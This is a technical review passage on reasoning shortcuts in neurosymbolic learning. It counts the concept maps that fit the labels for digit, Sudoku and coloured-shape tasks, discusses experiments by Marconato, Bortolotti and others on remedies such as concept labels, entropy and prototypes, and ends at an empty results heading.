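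If several solutions exist, He and Li divide the number of values on which the solutions disagree by the total number of values. When all values are equally frequent, the asymptotic concept error is at most this ratio. For the sum of two digits modulo 9, a one-to-one encoder can swap 0 and 9, which leave the same remainder, but must read the other eight digits correctly, so the ratio is 2/10, or 0.2.

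Tasks that each have several solutions can also become learnable when combined. Neither the sum modulo 3 nor the sum modulo 4 determines the meaning of any of the ten digits, but only one solution satisfies both. Together, the two labels determine the sum modulo 12. Pairs of equal digits then require each reading to be either correct or off by 6, and pairs of different digits require the readings to be all correct or all off by 6. A 4 can't be off by 6, because neither 10 nor −2 is a digit, so every reading must be correct (derived). He and Li trained on both tasks together and report results in line with this prediction. The combined rule still fails the repeated-value condition, since a pair of 0s and a pair of 6s get the same two labels.

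*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) also studies one-to-one maps, but allows any set of constraints, including one from incomplete data. To guarantee correct concepts, the constraints must ensure that swapping two concept values never turns one valid map into another, but the paper shows that this isn't sufficient. Suppose the concepts are 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require that, modulo 3, the reading of a 1 is one more than the reading of a 0, and the reading of a 2 is one more than the reading of a 1. Any swap of two values violates a constraint, but an encoder can read 0, 1 and 2 as 1, 2 and 0, or as 2, 0 and 1, and satisfy both constraints. Checking only pairwise swaps would miss these rotations.

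The restriction to one-to-one maps can also hide shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues analyse MNIST-Half, a task with the digits 0 to 4 and only four training sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The intended map is the only one-to-one solution. But an ordinary shared encoder can give two digits the same reading, so it could read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still produce the correct sums 5 and 6 (derived). This contradicts Takemura and colleagues' statement that the restriction loses no generality for deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts. Their software can also search without the restriction, and a developer should use this option when some digit combinations are missing from training.

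When every combination of values occurs in the data, restricting the search to one-to-one maps is harmless (derived). Suppose a label-consistent encoder gives the values i and i′ the same reading. Replacing an i with an i′ in any input then leaves the predicted label unchanged. Since all predicted labels are correct, the correct label doesn't change either. Swapping i and i′ everywhere is therefore a one-to-one shortcut, which the restricted search would find.

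Testing exactly whether a task is free of one-to-one shortcuts can take a lot of computation. Takemura and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete. A single shortcut is quick to verify and proves that the task is unsafe, but showing that none exists is as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution, and no known algorithm does this efficiently in every case. A solver can search the possible maps for ten digits, but the search becomes difficult with larger vocabularies and more complicated constraints. If the search finds shortcuts, a few annotations may be enough to remove them. In the modulo-3 example, fixing the reading of one value excludes both rotations.

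## Wrong concept maps that a shared encoder still allows

A shared encoder maps a digit to the same concept in every position, but that concept can be wrong. Some of these errors never change the label. Others change it only for digit combinations missing from the training data. If the model also learns the rule that maps concepts to labels, it can learn one that compensates for the wrong concepts.

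### Renamings that leave every label unchanged

For the parity of two bits, a shared encoder can map every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. This flips both bits of every input, so the parity stays correct. An encoder with a constant output does not fit the labels, because the predicted parity is then always 0. Two of the four possible shared maps therefore fit the labels, and the same two remain for any larger even number of bits (derived). With four bits, sharing weights reduces the number of maps that fit the labels from eight to two. The separate networks in the four-bit experiment got about half of the bits right, whereas a shared encoder that fits all labels gets either every bit right or every bit wrong.

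The flip is a renaming, a one-to-one map π from true values to predicted values. A renaming fits any data set for a rule if

rule(π(g₁), …, π(gₖ)) = rule(g₁, …, gₖ) for all combinations (g₁, …, gₖ)

More data can't remove such a renaming, because there is no combination for which it produces a wrong label.

Sudoku allows far more wrong concept maps. Suppose a model receives the 81 cells of a completed board as images and predicts only whether the board is valid. A board is valid if no digit repeats in any row, column or block, so the digits' numerical values don't matter. Swapping the 3s and 7s, for example, doesn't change whether a board is valid. All 9! = 362,880 renamings of the digits therefore fit the labels.

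If the training data contain at least one valid board, the only shared maps that satisfy the rule are the 362,880 that give each digit a different reading (derived). Each row of a valid board contains all nine digits, so an encoder that gave two digits the same reading would produce a row with a repeated digit, which breaks the rule. Adding more valid boards does not reduce the count.

An encoder with such a renaming sorts the images into the right nine groups but gives the groups the wrong names. This does no harm while the model only checks boards, but it would produce wrong sums in a task that adds the digits in two cells. Correcting the names takes little annotation, since annotated images of eight digits also settle the name of the ninth. A second training label that uses the numerical values would work too. For example, if the model also had to predict the sum of two cells, and every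 pair of different digits occurred, only the identity would remain (derived).

### Values that the encoder can merge

A rule with few labels often allows an encoder to give several values the same reading. Bortolotti and colleagues study this in their 2025 paper with a task called MNIST-SumParity, in which the label states whether the sum of two digits is odd. With all 100 pairs in the data, a shared map a must satisfy

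a(x) + a(y) is odd exactly when x + y is odd

for all digits x and y. This leaves two possibilities. Either the encoder reads even digits as even and odd digits as odd, or it reads even digits as odd and odd digits as even. In both cases it can choose freely among five readings for each of the ten digits, which gives 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 maps (derived). Only 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800 of them give ten different readings. The other 99.85% merge at least two digits.

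The restrictions on the architecture still rule out nearly all the maps that an unrestricted extractor could learn. Each of the two labels corresponds to 50 pairs, so an unrestricted extractor has 50¹⁰⁰, or about 7.9 × 10¹⁶⁹, label-consistent maps. Two separate networks have 2 × 5²⁰, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ (derived). When the label is the full sum, however, the same shared encoder allows only the identity, because the label then takes 19 values instead of two.

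Merging concepts is worse than renaming them because it destroys information. If an encoder outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, you can't tell from its output whether the image showed a 4 or an 8, even with a complete list of which digits each output stands for.

Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on this task with the correct rule and one network for both digits. Over five runs, the average F1 score was 99 out of 100 on the labels and 43 on the concepts. They matched predicted values to true digits as favourably as possible before computing the concept score, so a pure renaming would not have lowered it. They also measured how far the encoder merges values, where 0 means no merging, and found 0.36, compared with 0.01 for the full sum.

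A variant of the task leaves out every pair with an even digit on the left and an odd digit on the right. For a shared encoder with the parity rule, a 4 followed by a 7 gives the same constraint as a 7 followed by a 4, so the same 19,531,250 maps fit (derived). Yet DeepProbLog's concept score was 59 this time, and the measure of merging fell to 0.08. The number of maps can't explain this difference, so training must have found different maps among them. Bortolotti and colleagues suspect a simplicity bias, a tendency of networks to learn simpler functions. Such a bias would favour maps with few different readings.

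### Digit pairs missing from the training data

The full sum of two digits guarantees correct concepts only if the right pairs occur in training. Marconato and colleagues removed most of them in MNIST-EvenOdd, which keeps 16 of the 100 ordered pairs. Eight contain only even digits and eight only odd digits. Apart from the order of the digits, these are the sums:

| Even digits | Odd digits |
|---|---|
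| 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

The even sums link the digits in a chain, 0 with 6, 6 with 4, 4 with 8, and 8 with 2. If the encoder reads a 0 as t, it must read a 6 as 6 − t to keep their sum correct. Continuing along the chain, 0, 2 and 4 all move up by t, while 6 and 8 move down by t. The shift t can't be less than 0, because no digit lies below 0, or more than 5, because a 4 can't become more than a 9. Among the odd digits, 1 and 3 move up by some shift u while 5, 7 and 9 move down by u, and u also ranges from 0 to 5.

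| Shift | Readings of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | Readings of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 3, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 7, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 8, 2, 4 | 5, 7, 1, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 | 6, 8, 0, 2, 4 |

No sum contains both an even and an odd digit, so the encoder can combine any entry of the middle column with any entry of the last. This gives 6 × 6 = 36 label-consistent maps (derived). Marconato and colleagues report 7 × 7 = 49 in their appendix. In listing the possible readings of an 8, they exclude 3, which the last row of the table shows to be possible. They also include 2 and 9, which are impossible because reading an 8 as 2 would require reading a 4 as 10, and reading it as 9 would require reading a 0 as −1.

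Two separate networks have 1,296 label-consistent maps, compared with 36 for the shared encoder. An unrestricted extractor has 63⁸, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁴, ways to fit the 16 training pairs alone (derived). Isolation and shared weights remove almost all shortcuts here too, but the 35 that remain are severe. Any shift other than 0 misreads all five digits of its group, so 25 of the 36 maps read no digit correctly. With both shifts at 5, the encoder reads a 3 and a 4 as an 8 and a 9, so the model would output 17 instead of 7 for this pair, which never occurs in training.

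Adding that pair to the training data would remove all 35 shortcuts, while millions of new images of the existing 16 pairs would remove none (derived). Both a 3 and a 4 move up, so a training example with the sum 7 requires t + u = 0. Neither shift can be negative, so both must be 0.

### What the models needed besides a shared encoder

Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of models on MNIST-EvenOdd, all with a shared encoder. They then added three measures, separately and in combination. The first was image reconstruction, with additional variables for handwriting style. The second was an entropy term that rewards the encoder for using all ten digits equally often across the data set. The third was concept labels, provided only for images of 4 and 9. The table shows average F1 scores over ten runs, with the label score first and the concept score second.

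| Added to the label loss | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
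| Entropy and concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Without additions, every concept score was below 1. This is worse than random guessing among ten digits, but expected from maps that misread all ten. Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three different digits in their best runs. Two of the 36 maps use only three digits, one with 2, 4 and 6 and the other with 3, 5 and 7 (derived).

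Reconstruction should in theory rule out all but four of the 36 maps, because only those four give every training pair a different reading. They are the identity, one map that misreads the even digits, and two that misread every digit (derived). In practice, reconstruction alone left all concept scores near 0 and lowered the label scores of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. Marconato and colleagues conclude that it interfered with the two methods' main objective.

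The entropy term can discourage merging, but it doesn't distinguish between the two label-consistent maps that use all ten digits (derived). These are the identity and the map with both shifts at 5, which exchanges even and odd digits. Both score equally well on entropy because renaming the digits doesn't change how evenly an encoder uses them.

Concept labels can rule out the wrong maps that a shared encoder still allows. Reading a 4 correctly forces t = 0, and reading a 9 correctly forces u = 0, so annotating these two digits leaves only the identity. By the count, labels alone should have been enough, but with them DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks still scored below 1 on the concepts. DeepProbLog's best run misread even the annotated digits. Since the identity satisfies both the sums and the annotations, this run can't have reached the optimum of the combined objective. For Logic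 Tensor Networks, Marconato and colleagues found that the concept labels disturbed the original training objective, so they gave them a weight of 0.01. They chose each method's settings mainly by its score on the task labels in held-out data, which is common practice but doesn't favor correct concepts.

Combining entropy with concept labels worked for these two methods, probably because entropy discourages merging and the labels rule out swapping even and odd digits. Adding reconstruction raised DeepProbLog's score from 88.0 to 96.2 and reduced the variation between runs.

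The semantic loss never exceeded 61.5. In this experiment it had an extra small network that predicted the label directly from the encoder's outputs, so the predicted label didn't have to equal the sum of the predicted digits. The model could read 4 and 9 correctly, misread other digits and still give the right answers. The argument that two annotated digits determine the other eight depends on the addition rule, which this model could bypass.

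### Learning sum and product together

Training on a second rule for the same digits can replace concept labels. In MNIST-AddMul, also from Marconato and colleagues, the only inputs are the digit pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). The models again used a shared encoder and learned to predict the sum, the product or both.

The sums 1, 2 and 4 allow two maps, the identity and one that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The products 0, 0 and 3 force the encoder to read a 0 correctly. It can still swap 1 and 3, and it can read a 2 as any digit, because 0 times any digit is 0. Marconato and colleagues count 2 × 4 = 8 maps for the product, which assumes that the encoder can output only the digits 0 to 3. Their encoder has ten outputs, and the wrong map for the sums uses the output 4, so the count should be 2 × 10 = 20 (derived). Only the identity satisfies both tasks, because the products fix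 the reading of 0 and the sums then determine the readings of 1, 2 and 3.

| Trained to predict | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Product only | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Sum and product | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

The label score again comes first and the concept score second. The zeros for the sum match the count, since the only shortcut misreads all four digits. With the product alone, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks never predicted a 2 correctly, while DeepProbLog got only the 0 right. Joint training worked for all three methods without concept labels, even though the model never received more than three digit pairs. But Marconato and colleagues note that collecting such related tasks may be impractical.

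### Why a few concept labels go further

Annotating images of 4 helps a shared encoder more than an unrestricted extractor. The encoder applies the reading it learns to every pair that contains a 4. An extractor that receives both digits together can learn to read a 4 correctly next to a 6 and still misread a 4 next to an 8, because the two pairs are different inputs.

Marconato and colleagues derived the cost of annotation for unrestricted extractors in their short 2023 paper. Let n(y) be the number of concept vectors that lead to label y, and v(y) the number of these that the developer annotates. With exhaustive data, the number of label-consistent maps is

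the product over all labels y of n(y)^(n(y) − v(y))

A factor equals 1 only if n(y) = 1 or if the developer annotates every concept vector with that label. For the sum of two digits, the developer must annotate 98 of the 100 pairs, all except (0, 0) and (9, 9). Perfect reconstruction changes each factor to (n(y) − v(y))!, so one pair can go unannotated for each of the 17 sums from 1 to 17, which still leaves 81 pairs to annotate (derived). Marconato and colleagues conclude that the required number of annotations grows linearly with the number of concept combinations. Four digits have 10,000 combinations.

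With a shared encoder, a developer never has to annotate more than the ten digit values, however many digits the input contains, and often fewer are enough. For the shared encoder, the table gives the smallest number of annotated values that rules out every concept map except the identity. For the unrestricted extractor, it gives the number of combinations that a developer would have to annotate to get correct concepts on the training data.

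| Task | Label-consistent maps of a shared encoder | Values to annotate | Combinations to annotate without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of two bits | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 36 | 2 | 16 |
| Validity of Sudoku boards | 362,880 | 8 | every board |
| Parity of the sum of two digits | 19,531,250 | 10 | 100 |

All of these numbers are derived, but Marconato and colleagues also give the two values for MNIST-EvenOdd. The parity of the sum needs the most annotations because the encoder can choose each reading almost independently of the others. The first annotated digit settles whether even digits are read as even and leaves 5⁹ = 1,953,125 maps, and each further digit divides the remaining number by 5. A map that merges values therefore takes more annotations to correct than a renaming, where each reading can be used only once and every annotation leaves fewer options for the other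 values.

To annotate a value, the developer must provide enough images of it for the encoder to recognize new ones, so each row of such a list requires more than one image. The numbers also depend on training finding an optimum of the combined objective, and the MNIST-EvenOdd models trained with concept labels alone did not reach one.

### When the model also learns the rule

Some systems are given no rule and learn one together with the concepts. For two digits, the learned rule can be a table with 100 entries, one for each pair of readings. Suppose a shared encoder reads 3 as 7 and 7 as 3 in the full addition task. With the addition rule given, the system would predict a sum of 14 for two images of 3. A learned rule can compensate by assigning the sum 6 to the pair of readings (7, 7) and adjusting the other entries in the same way.

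All 10! = 3,628,800 renamings of the digits therefore fit the labels if the model can learn its own table. No other shared map fits, because an encoder that merged the digits x and y would give the pairs (x, 0) and (y, 0) the same reading, and one table entry can't give two different sums (derived).

Bortolotti and colleagues don't count such renamings as failures. They say a model has the intended semantics if its concepts match the true ones up to their order and a one-to-one renaming of the values, and the rule undoes these changes. Such a model gives the correct label for every combination, including those missing from training. A user only has to find out which reading stands for which digit before inspecting the concepts or reusing them with another rule. A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair of extractor and rule that fits the labels perfectly but lacks the intended semantics. The concepts,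 the rule, or both may be wrong.

Full addition has no joint shortcuts by this definition if the model processes the digits separately. If it processes them together, the extractor could do the addition itself and output the result as concepts. For an 8 and a 7 it would output 1 and 5, and the rule would only have to read these as 15. More generally, any extractor that maps the 100 digit pairs to 100 different outputs gives correct sums when combined with a suitable table. There are 100!, or about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷, such extractors, and only about 2.6 × 10¹³ of them count as renamings or reorderings (derived). Bortolotti and colleagues assume separate processing in all their counts and write that the numbers would grow proportionally without it. This can't be true of addition, where the number of joint shortcuts rises from zero.

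Joint shortcuts exist for the parity of the sum even with a shared encoder. Bortolotti and colleagues counted them for smaller sets of digits, partly with an approximate method.

| Number of digits | Shortcuts with the rule given | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 6 | 2,980 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 17,400 |
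| 8 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

The third column is so large because it counts rules separately even when they differ only in entries that the model never uses. An encoder that reduces eight digits to two readings uses four of the 64 table entries, and the other 60 can contain anything. The last column counts such rules only once. The numbers are about twice what a shared encoder with fixed positions would allow, apparently because the program also lets the two digits swap places (derived).

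When the rule is learned, the only condition on a shared encoder is that it never gives an even digit and an odd digit the same reading. For all ten digits, 833,763,690 maps meet this condition, about 43 times as many as when the rule is given. Only 3,628,800 of them are renamings (derived).

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several systems that learn both parts, each with one network for both digits. Deep Symbolic Learning fills in a table of rules using fuzzy logic, and a variant uses probabilities instead. They also tested a concept bottleneck model and a self-explainable neural network, which has to reconstruct its input. To score a rule, they fed it the true digits, renamed to match the encoder's readings, and compared its output with the correct labels. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for labels, concepts and rule, in that order.

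| Model | Full sum | Parity of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 98 / 99 / 100 | 90 / 9 / 54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 / 98 / 100 | 94 / 7 / 52 |
| Probabilistic variant | 91 / 92 / 90 | 99 / 7 / 50 |
| Self-explainable network | 97 / 80 / 75 | 99 / 49 / 53 |

On the full sum, three of the four models learned good concepts and good rules, as expected in the absence of joint shortcuts. The concept bottleneck relied on an entropy term for this result. Without it, the label score stayed at 98, but the concept score fell to 74 and the rule score to 37.

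When the label was the parity of the sum, no model learned the intended concepts or the intended rule. Deep Symbolic Learning and its variant identified 20% and 22% of the digits correctly after matching. An encoder that outputs only two different digits would score about the same, since matching can make it right for only two of the ten digits. It would use only four of the rule table's 100 entries, and the labels would never determine the other 96. This would explain why the learned rules scored about 50, close to guessing between two labels (derived).

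Missing combinations are also a bigger problem when the rule is learned. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck on the parity task without pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. If the parity rule is given, a shared encoder that fits the training pairs also gets the missing ones right, because the rule treats both orders alike (derived). A learned rule can fit the training pairs and still get the missing ones wrong. For example, the encoder can output 1 for odd digits and 0 for even ones, and the rule can subtract the right output from the left. This gives the correct label for all training pairs, but −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. The trained model scored 99 on the familiar kinds of pairs and 1 on the missing kind.

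Concept labels for all digits raised the score on the missing pairs only to 40. Training the rule directly on true digits and their labels left that score at 1. Using both kinds of supervision raised it to 97, although the learned rule scored only 69 on these pairs and varied greatly between runs.

On the parity task with all pairs, Bortolotti and colleagues tried three less demanding remedies: reconstruction, entropy and contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. None of them improved the concepts or the rule beyond what concept labels achieved, even in combination. Contrastive learning kept the encoder from merging digits, but the concepts remained poor.

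## Objects with several attributes

The rules so far use one attribute of each digit, but a rule may use several attributes of an object, such as the shape and colour of a red square. Cropping keeps neighbouring objects out of a network's input, but it can't remove the square's colour and leave its shape, because both lie in the same pixels. A shared encoder can therefore still confuse the attributes of a single object.

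With three shapes and three colours, there are nine kinds of object. A shared encoder can map each kind to any of the nine shape-colour combinations, so there are 9⁹ = 387,420,489 possible deterministic maps. If the predicted shape depended only on the true shape, and the predicted colour only on the true colour, there would be 3³ = 27 maps for each attribute and 27 × 27 = 729 in total.

### Reading shape as colour

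Suppose the label says whether all objects in an image share a shape or all share a colour. An encoder could derive its shape output from the colour, giving "square" for red, "circle" for blue and "triangle" for yellow, and derive its colour output from the shape using the same pairs in reverse. The table shows its output for each kind of object.

| True colour | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
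| Red | red square | blue square | yellow square |
| Blue | red circle | blue circle | yellow circle |
| Yellow | red triangle | blue triangle | yellow triangle |

Three red objects with different shapes have the label "yes" because they share a colour. The encoder classifies them as three squares in different colours, which also gives "yes". The label stays correct in every image, because objects that share a colour always get the same predicted shape, and objects that share a shape always get the same predicted colour. This map doesn't depend on an object's position or neighbours, so neither processing objects in isolation nor sharing weights rules it out. The encoder classifies three of the nine kinds of object correctly and gets both attributes of the other six wrong.

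As with digits, separate output heads or separate networks do not help if each receives the whole object. A developer would have to remove the unwanted information from the input, for example by giving one network only the object's silhouette and the other only its average colour. Converting the image to greyscale might not remove all the colour information, since yellow is usually brighter than blue. Such filters suit flat, single-coloured shapes but are harder to design for colour and material in a photograph, because both affect an object's shading.

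### How many maps different rules allow

For the rule in the example, the encoder can't merge two kinds of object. If it gave a red square and a red circle the same reading, the two would get the same label when paired with a blue circle. Those labels must differ, because the blue circle shares a shape with the red circle and nothing with the red square. A similar comparison separates every other pair. The encoder must also preserve which objects have an attribute in common. In a grid like the one above, it can therefore reorder the rows, reorder the columns, and swap rows with columns, which gives 2 × 3! × 3! = 72 label-consistent maps (derived). Half of these maps swap shape with colour, and the rest only rename the values within each attribute.

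Other rules leave far more maps. The table assumes that the training data contain all 81 ordered pairs of objects, and all its counts are derived.

| The label says whether two objects share | Shared encoder | One map per attribute |
|---|---|---|
| a shape or a colour | 72 | 36 |
| both shape and colour | 362,880 | 36 |
| a shape | 118,098 | 162 |

When the label depends on whether objects share both attributes, the encoder only has to give each kind of object a different output, and any of the 9! one-to-one maps does that. Most of these maps mix the attributes rather than swap them, so the predicted shape depends on both the true shape and the true colour. When the label depends only on whether objects share a shape, the encoder must tell the shapes apart, but its colour output can be anything.

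All these rules compare objects with each other and never refer to a particular shape or colour. They also fail the condition of Wang and colleagues, since two identical objects get the label "yes" whatever they look like. If the model must also predict a second label, the number of red objects, it can no longer derive the colour output from the shape. This removes all 36 maps that confuse the attributes in the example and leaves 12 of the 72 (derived).

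CLE4EVR, an rsbench task with rendered 3D scenes modelled on CLEVR, uses the rule about sharing both attributes by default. Each object has one of ten shapes and one of ten colours, and the label indicates whether at least two objects match in both. Bortolotti and colleagues write that when all shapes and colours occur in training, the only shortcuts attribute one object's properties to another. They warn that if combinations are missing, a system can also confuse objects in other ways even if it processes them separately, for example by mistaking blue cones for red pyramids and vice versa.

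But that mistake can happen even with complete data, because an encoder that swaps the two kinds still reads equal objects as equal and different objects as different. In that case, a shared encoder has 100!, or about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷, maps that fit the rule, compared with about 1.3 × 10¹³ if each attribute had its own map (derived). Missing combinations make things worse by allowing merges. If pink rings and grey spheres never appear in the same image, the encoder can give both the same reading.

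### Trained models on Kandinsky patterns

rsbench compares trained models on Kand-Logic, but not on CLE4EVR. Each input in Kand-Logic is a set of images with three coloured objects each. In an image, the objects' shapes can be all the same, all different, or the same for exactly two objects, and so can their colours. The label is "yes" if all images have the same pattern for shapes or all have the same pattern for colours. If the data include all combinations, the same 72 maps fit as in the simpler example (derived).

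Bortolotti and colleagues trained each model ten times without restricting it to correct concepts. DeepProbLog reached an average F1 score of 87 out of 100 on the labels and 25 on the concepts, and Logic Tensor Networks reached 77 and 35. A concept bottleneck model given 20 labelled examples of red objects, squares and circles scored 59 on the concepts but only 36 on the labels. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the low label score to a linear final layer that can't express the rule.

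If all nine kinds of object are equally frequent, an encoder picked at random from the 72 maps reads a third of the shapes and a third of the colours correctly on average (derived). The two neuro-symbolic models have concept scores close to that level. However, their label scores show that some runs didn't fit the data, so the count of maps only partly explains these results. DeepProbLog also merged many values, scoring 0.69 on the measure where 0 means no merging. A shared encoder that fitted every label couldn't do this, so the merging must come from runs that missed some labels or from a network that received more than one object at a time.

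### Which objects to label

Concept labels can exclude the wrong maps, but the choice of objects to label matters. Labelling red squares reduces the 72 maps to 8, and labelling a second kind of object leaves 2. Labelling a red square, a blue circle and a yellow triangle covers every shape and colour, but it does not exclude the encoder in the table above, which reads all three correctly and confuses the attributes of every other object. Labelling a red square, a blue square and a red circle leaves only the identity map, even though no yellow object or triangle is labelled (derived).

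An experiment in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) shows the benefit of choosing carefully which objects to label. BEARS trains several extractors to fit the labels while disagreeing about the concepts as much as possible. Where they disagree, their average prediction is uncertain, so a developer can label those objects first.

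On a Kandinsky task, the researchers pretrained DeepProbLog on ten red squares and then requested concept labels for more objects. With 50 objects chosen by BEARS, concept accuracy exceeded 90%. It levelled off at about 75% when they chose objects at random or by the uncertainty of an ordinary DeepProbLog model. Label accuracy was high in every case, so it did not show how good the concepts were. By the count, only two more kinds of object would need labels after the red squares, but, as with digits, a network needs several images of each.

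### Learning to separate the attributes

Cropping can't separate an object's shape from its colour, so the network would have to learn to separate them. Research on disentangled representations, which store each factor of variation in its own part of a vector, has tried to do this from images alone. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about the model or the data.

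The argument is easiest to follow for two independent factors that both have a normal distribution with the same spread. If the factors are the two axes of a plane, rotating the plane by 45 degrees gives new coordinates that are also independent and normally distributed, but each depends on both original factors. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same images as before, so no quantity computed from the images alone can distinguish the original factors from the rotated ones. For factors with other continuous distributions, the proof transforms each one to a normal distribution, rotates, and then reverses the transformation. This gives infinitely many entangled representations that fit the images equally well.

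The theorem concerns continuous factors, but the nine coloured shapes have the same problem. If all nine are equally frequent, every one-to-one map keeps the frequencies equal and lets a decoder redraw each object perfectly. Images alone therefore cannot rule out any of the 9! = 362,880 such maps, and only 72 of them put shape and colour in separate outputs, in either order (derived).

Even a method that achieved the separation would leave those 72 maps. A concept extractor trained on "share a shape or a colour" would gain nothing from it, because the labels already exclude all other maps. For "share both shape and colour", the separation would reduce the number of maps from 362,880 to 72. It would not determine which output means shape or which value means red in either case.

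Pairs of images can provide some of the missing information. In *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images*, Korchemnyi, Kovalev and Panov (2024) train a network on pairs of objects that differ in only one attribute, such as a red cylinder and a purple cylinder. Their encoder represents each object by one vector per attribute, and builds each vector from a fixed list of random vectors, one for each possible value. The system then swaps the two colour vectors, and a decoder has to draw the purple cylinder from its own colour vector and the red cylinder's other vectors, and vice versa. The loss measures only the difference between the drawn and the real images.

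For this exchange, the system must be told which attribute differs. With ideal training, this ties one output to shape and another to colour, leaving the 36 maps that rename values within an attribute. Labels for a red square and a blue circle would then be enough to correct all the names. If the developer knows that one attribute differs but not which, the count stays at 72 (derived), and the pairs contain the same information as the labels of the "share a shape or a colour" rule.

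Korchemnyi and colleagues study the method on simple two-dimensional shapes and on CLEVR scenes, where they use the separate vectors to edit an object's properties. Rendering software can easily produce pairs that differ in exactly one attribute. Photographs rarely differ in this way, so for real scenes it may take less work to label a few objects directly.

### Prototype networks

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a few labelled examples throughout training instead. Their model has a separate network for each attribute, which turns an object into an embedding, a vector whose position should reflect the attribute's value. The prototype of a value is the average embedding of its labelled examples. To classify a new object, the model compares its embedding f(x) with every prototype μ:

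p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − μ_c‖²) / Σ over c′ of exp(−‖f(x) − μ_c′‖²)

The closest prototype gets the highest probability. Training combines a loss that penalizes the network for placing additional labelled examples far from the right prototype with the usual neuro-symbolic loss on inputs without concept labels. The system recomputes the prototypes as the network changes, so they remain tied to the labelled examples.

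If a value has no labelled example, the model places its prototype at the average of the known prototypes, plus random noise. The noise is small enough that, with 99% probability, the new prototype lies no further from the average than the most distant known one. The method needs labelled examples for at least two values of each attribute.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia derive how the neuro-symbolic loss L moves an embedding. Writing p_c for the probability of value c, the gradient is

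2 × Σ over c of (∂L/∂p_c) × p_c × (μ_c − Σ over c′ of p_c′ μ_c′)

A prototype far from the embedding has a small p_c, so it has little influence on the update. They argue that the update therefore depends on similarity to labelled examples as well as on the rule, unlike in a standard network. But a standard softmax layer has a gradient of the same form, with its weight vectors in place of 2μ_c (derived). That layer can change its weight vectors freely to satisfy the rule, whereas the prototypes must coincide with the embeddings of labelled objects.

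#### The theorem and its assumption

The paper also counts the deterministic maps that remain. In the notation used earlier, the number is

N = Σ over α in A of 1[ α reads every labelled value in g correctly and β(α(g)) = β(g), for every g in supp(G) ]

This is the same count as for dense labelling, where the developer labels a value every time it occurs in the data. If every value has at least one labelled example, only the identity mapping remains, so one example per value would be as effective as thousands.

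Besides the two assumptions of the original count, the result requires the embeddings to form well-separated clusters. Andolfi and Giunchiglia explain that all objects with the same value then lie closest to the same prototype, which may be the wrong one. If all squares lie closest to one prototype and a labelled square defines the prototype for "square", the model classifies every square correctly.

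For objects with several attributes, this assumption presupposes much of what the method should achieve, because it requires the shape network to group objects by shape. The formal version is weaker and requires a one-to-one map between whole combinations of attribute values, so the nearest shape prototype may depend on the colour. Under this version, one example per value isn't enough. With labels for a red square, a blue circle and a yellow triangle, the shape network can group objects by colour and the colour network can group them by shape. The model then confuses the two attributes, even though the clusters are well separated, all labelled objects are classified correctly and the rule holds (derived). Labelled examples of all nine combinations would rule this out.

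When the separate networks for each attribute receive the same object, the labelled examples have to teach each network which attribute to use. The paper's claim that separate networks enforce disentanglement by construction is therefore false in this case.

#### Measured results

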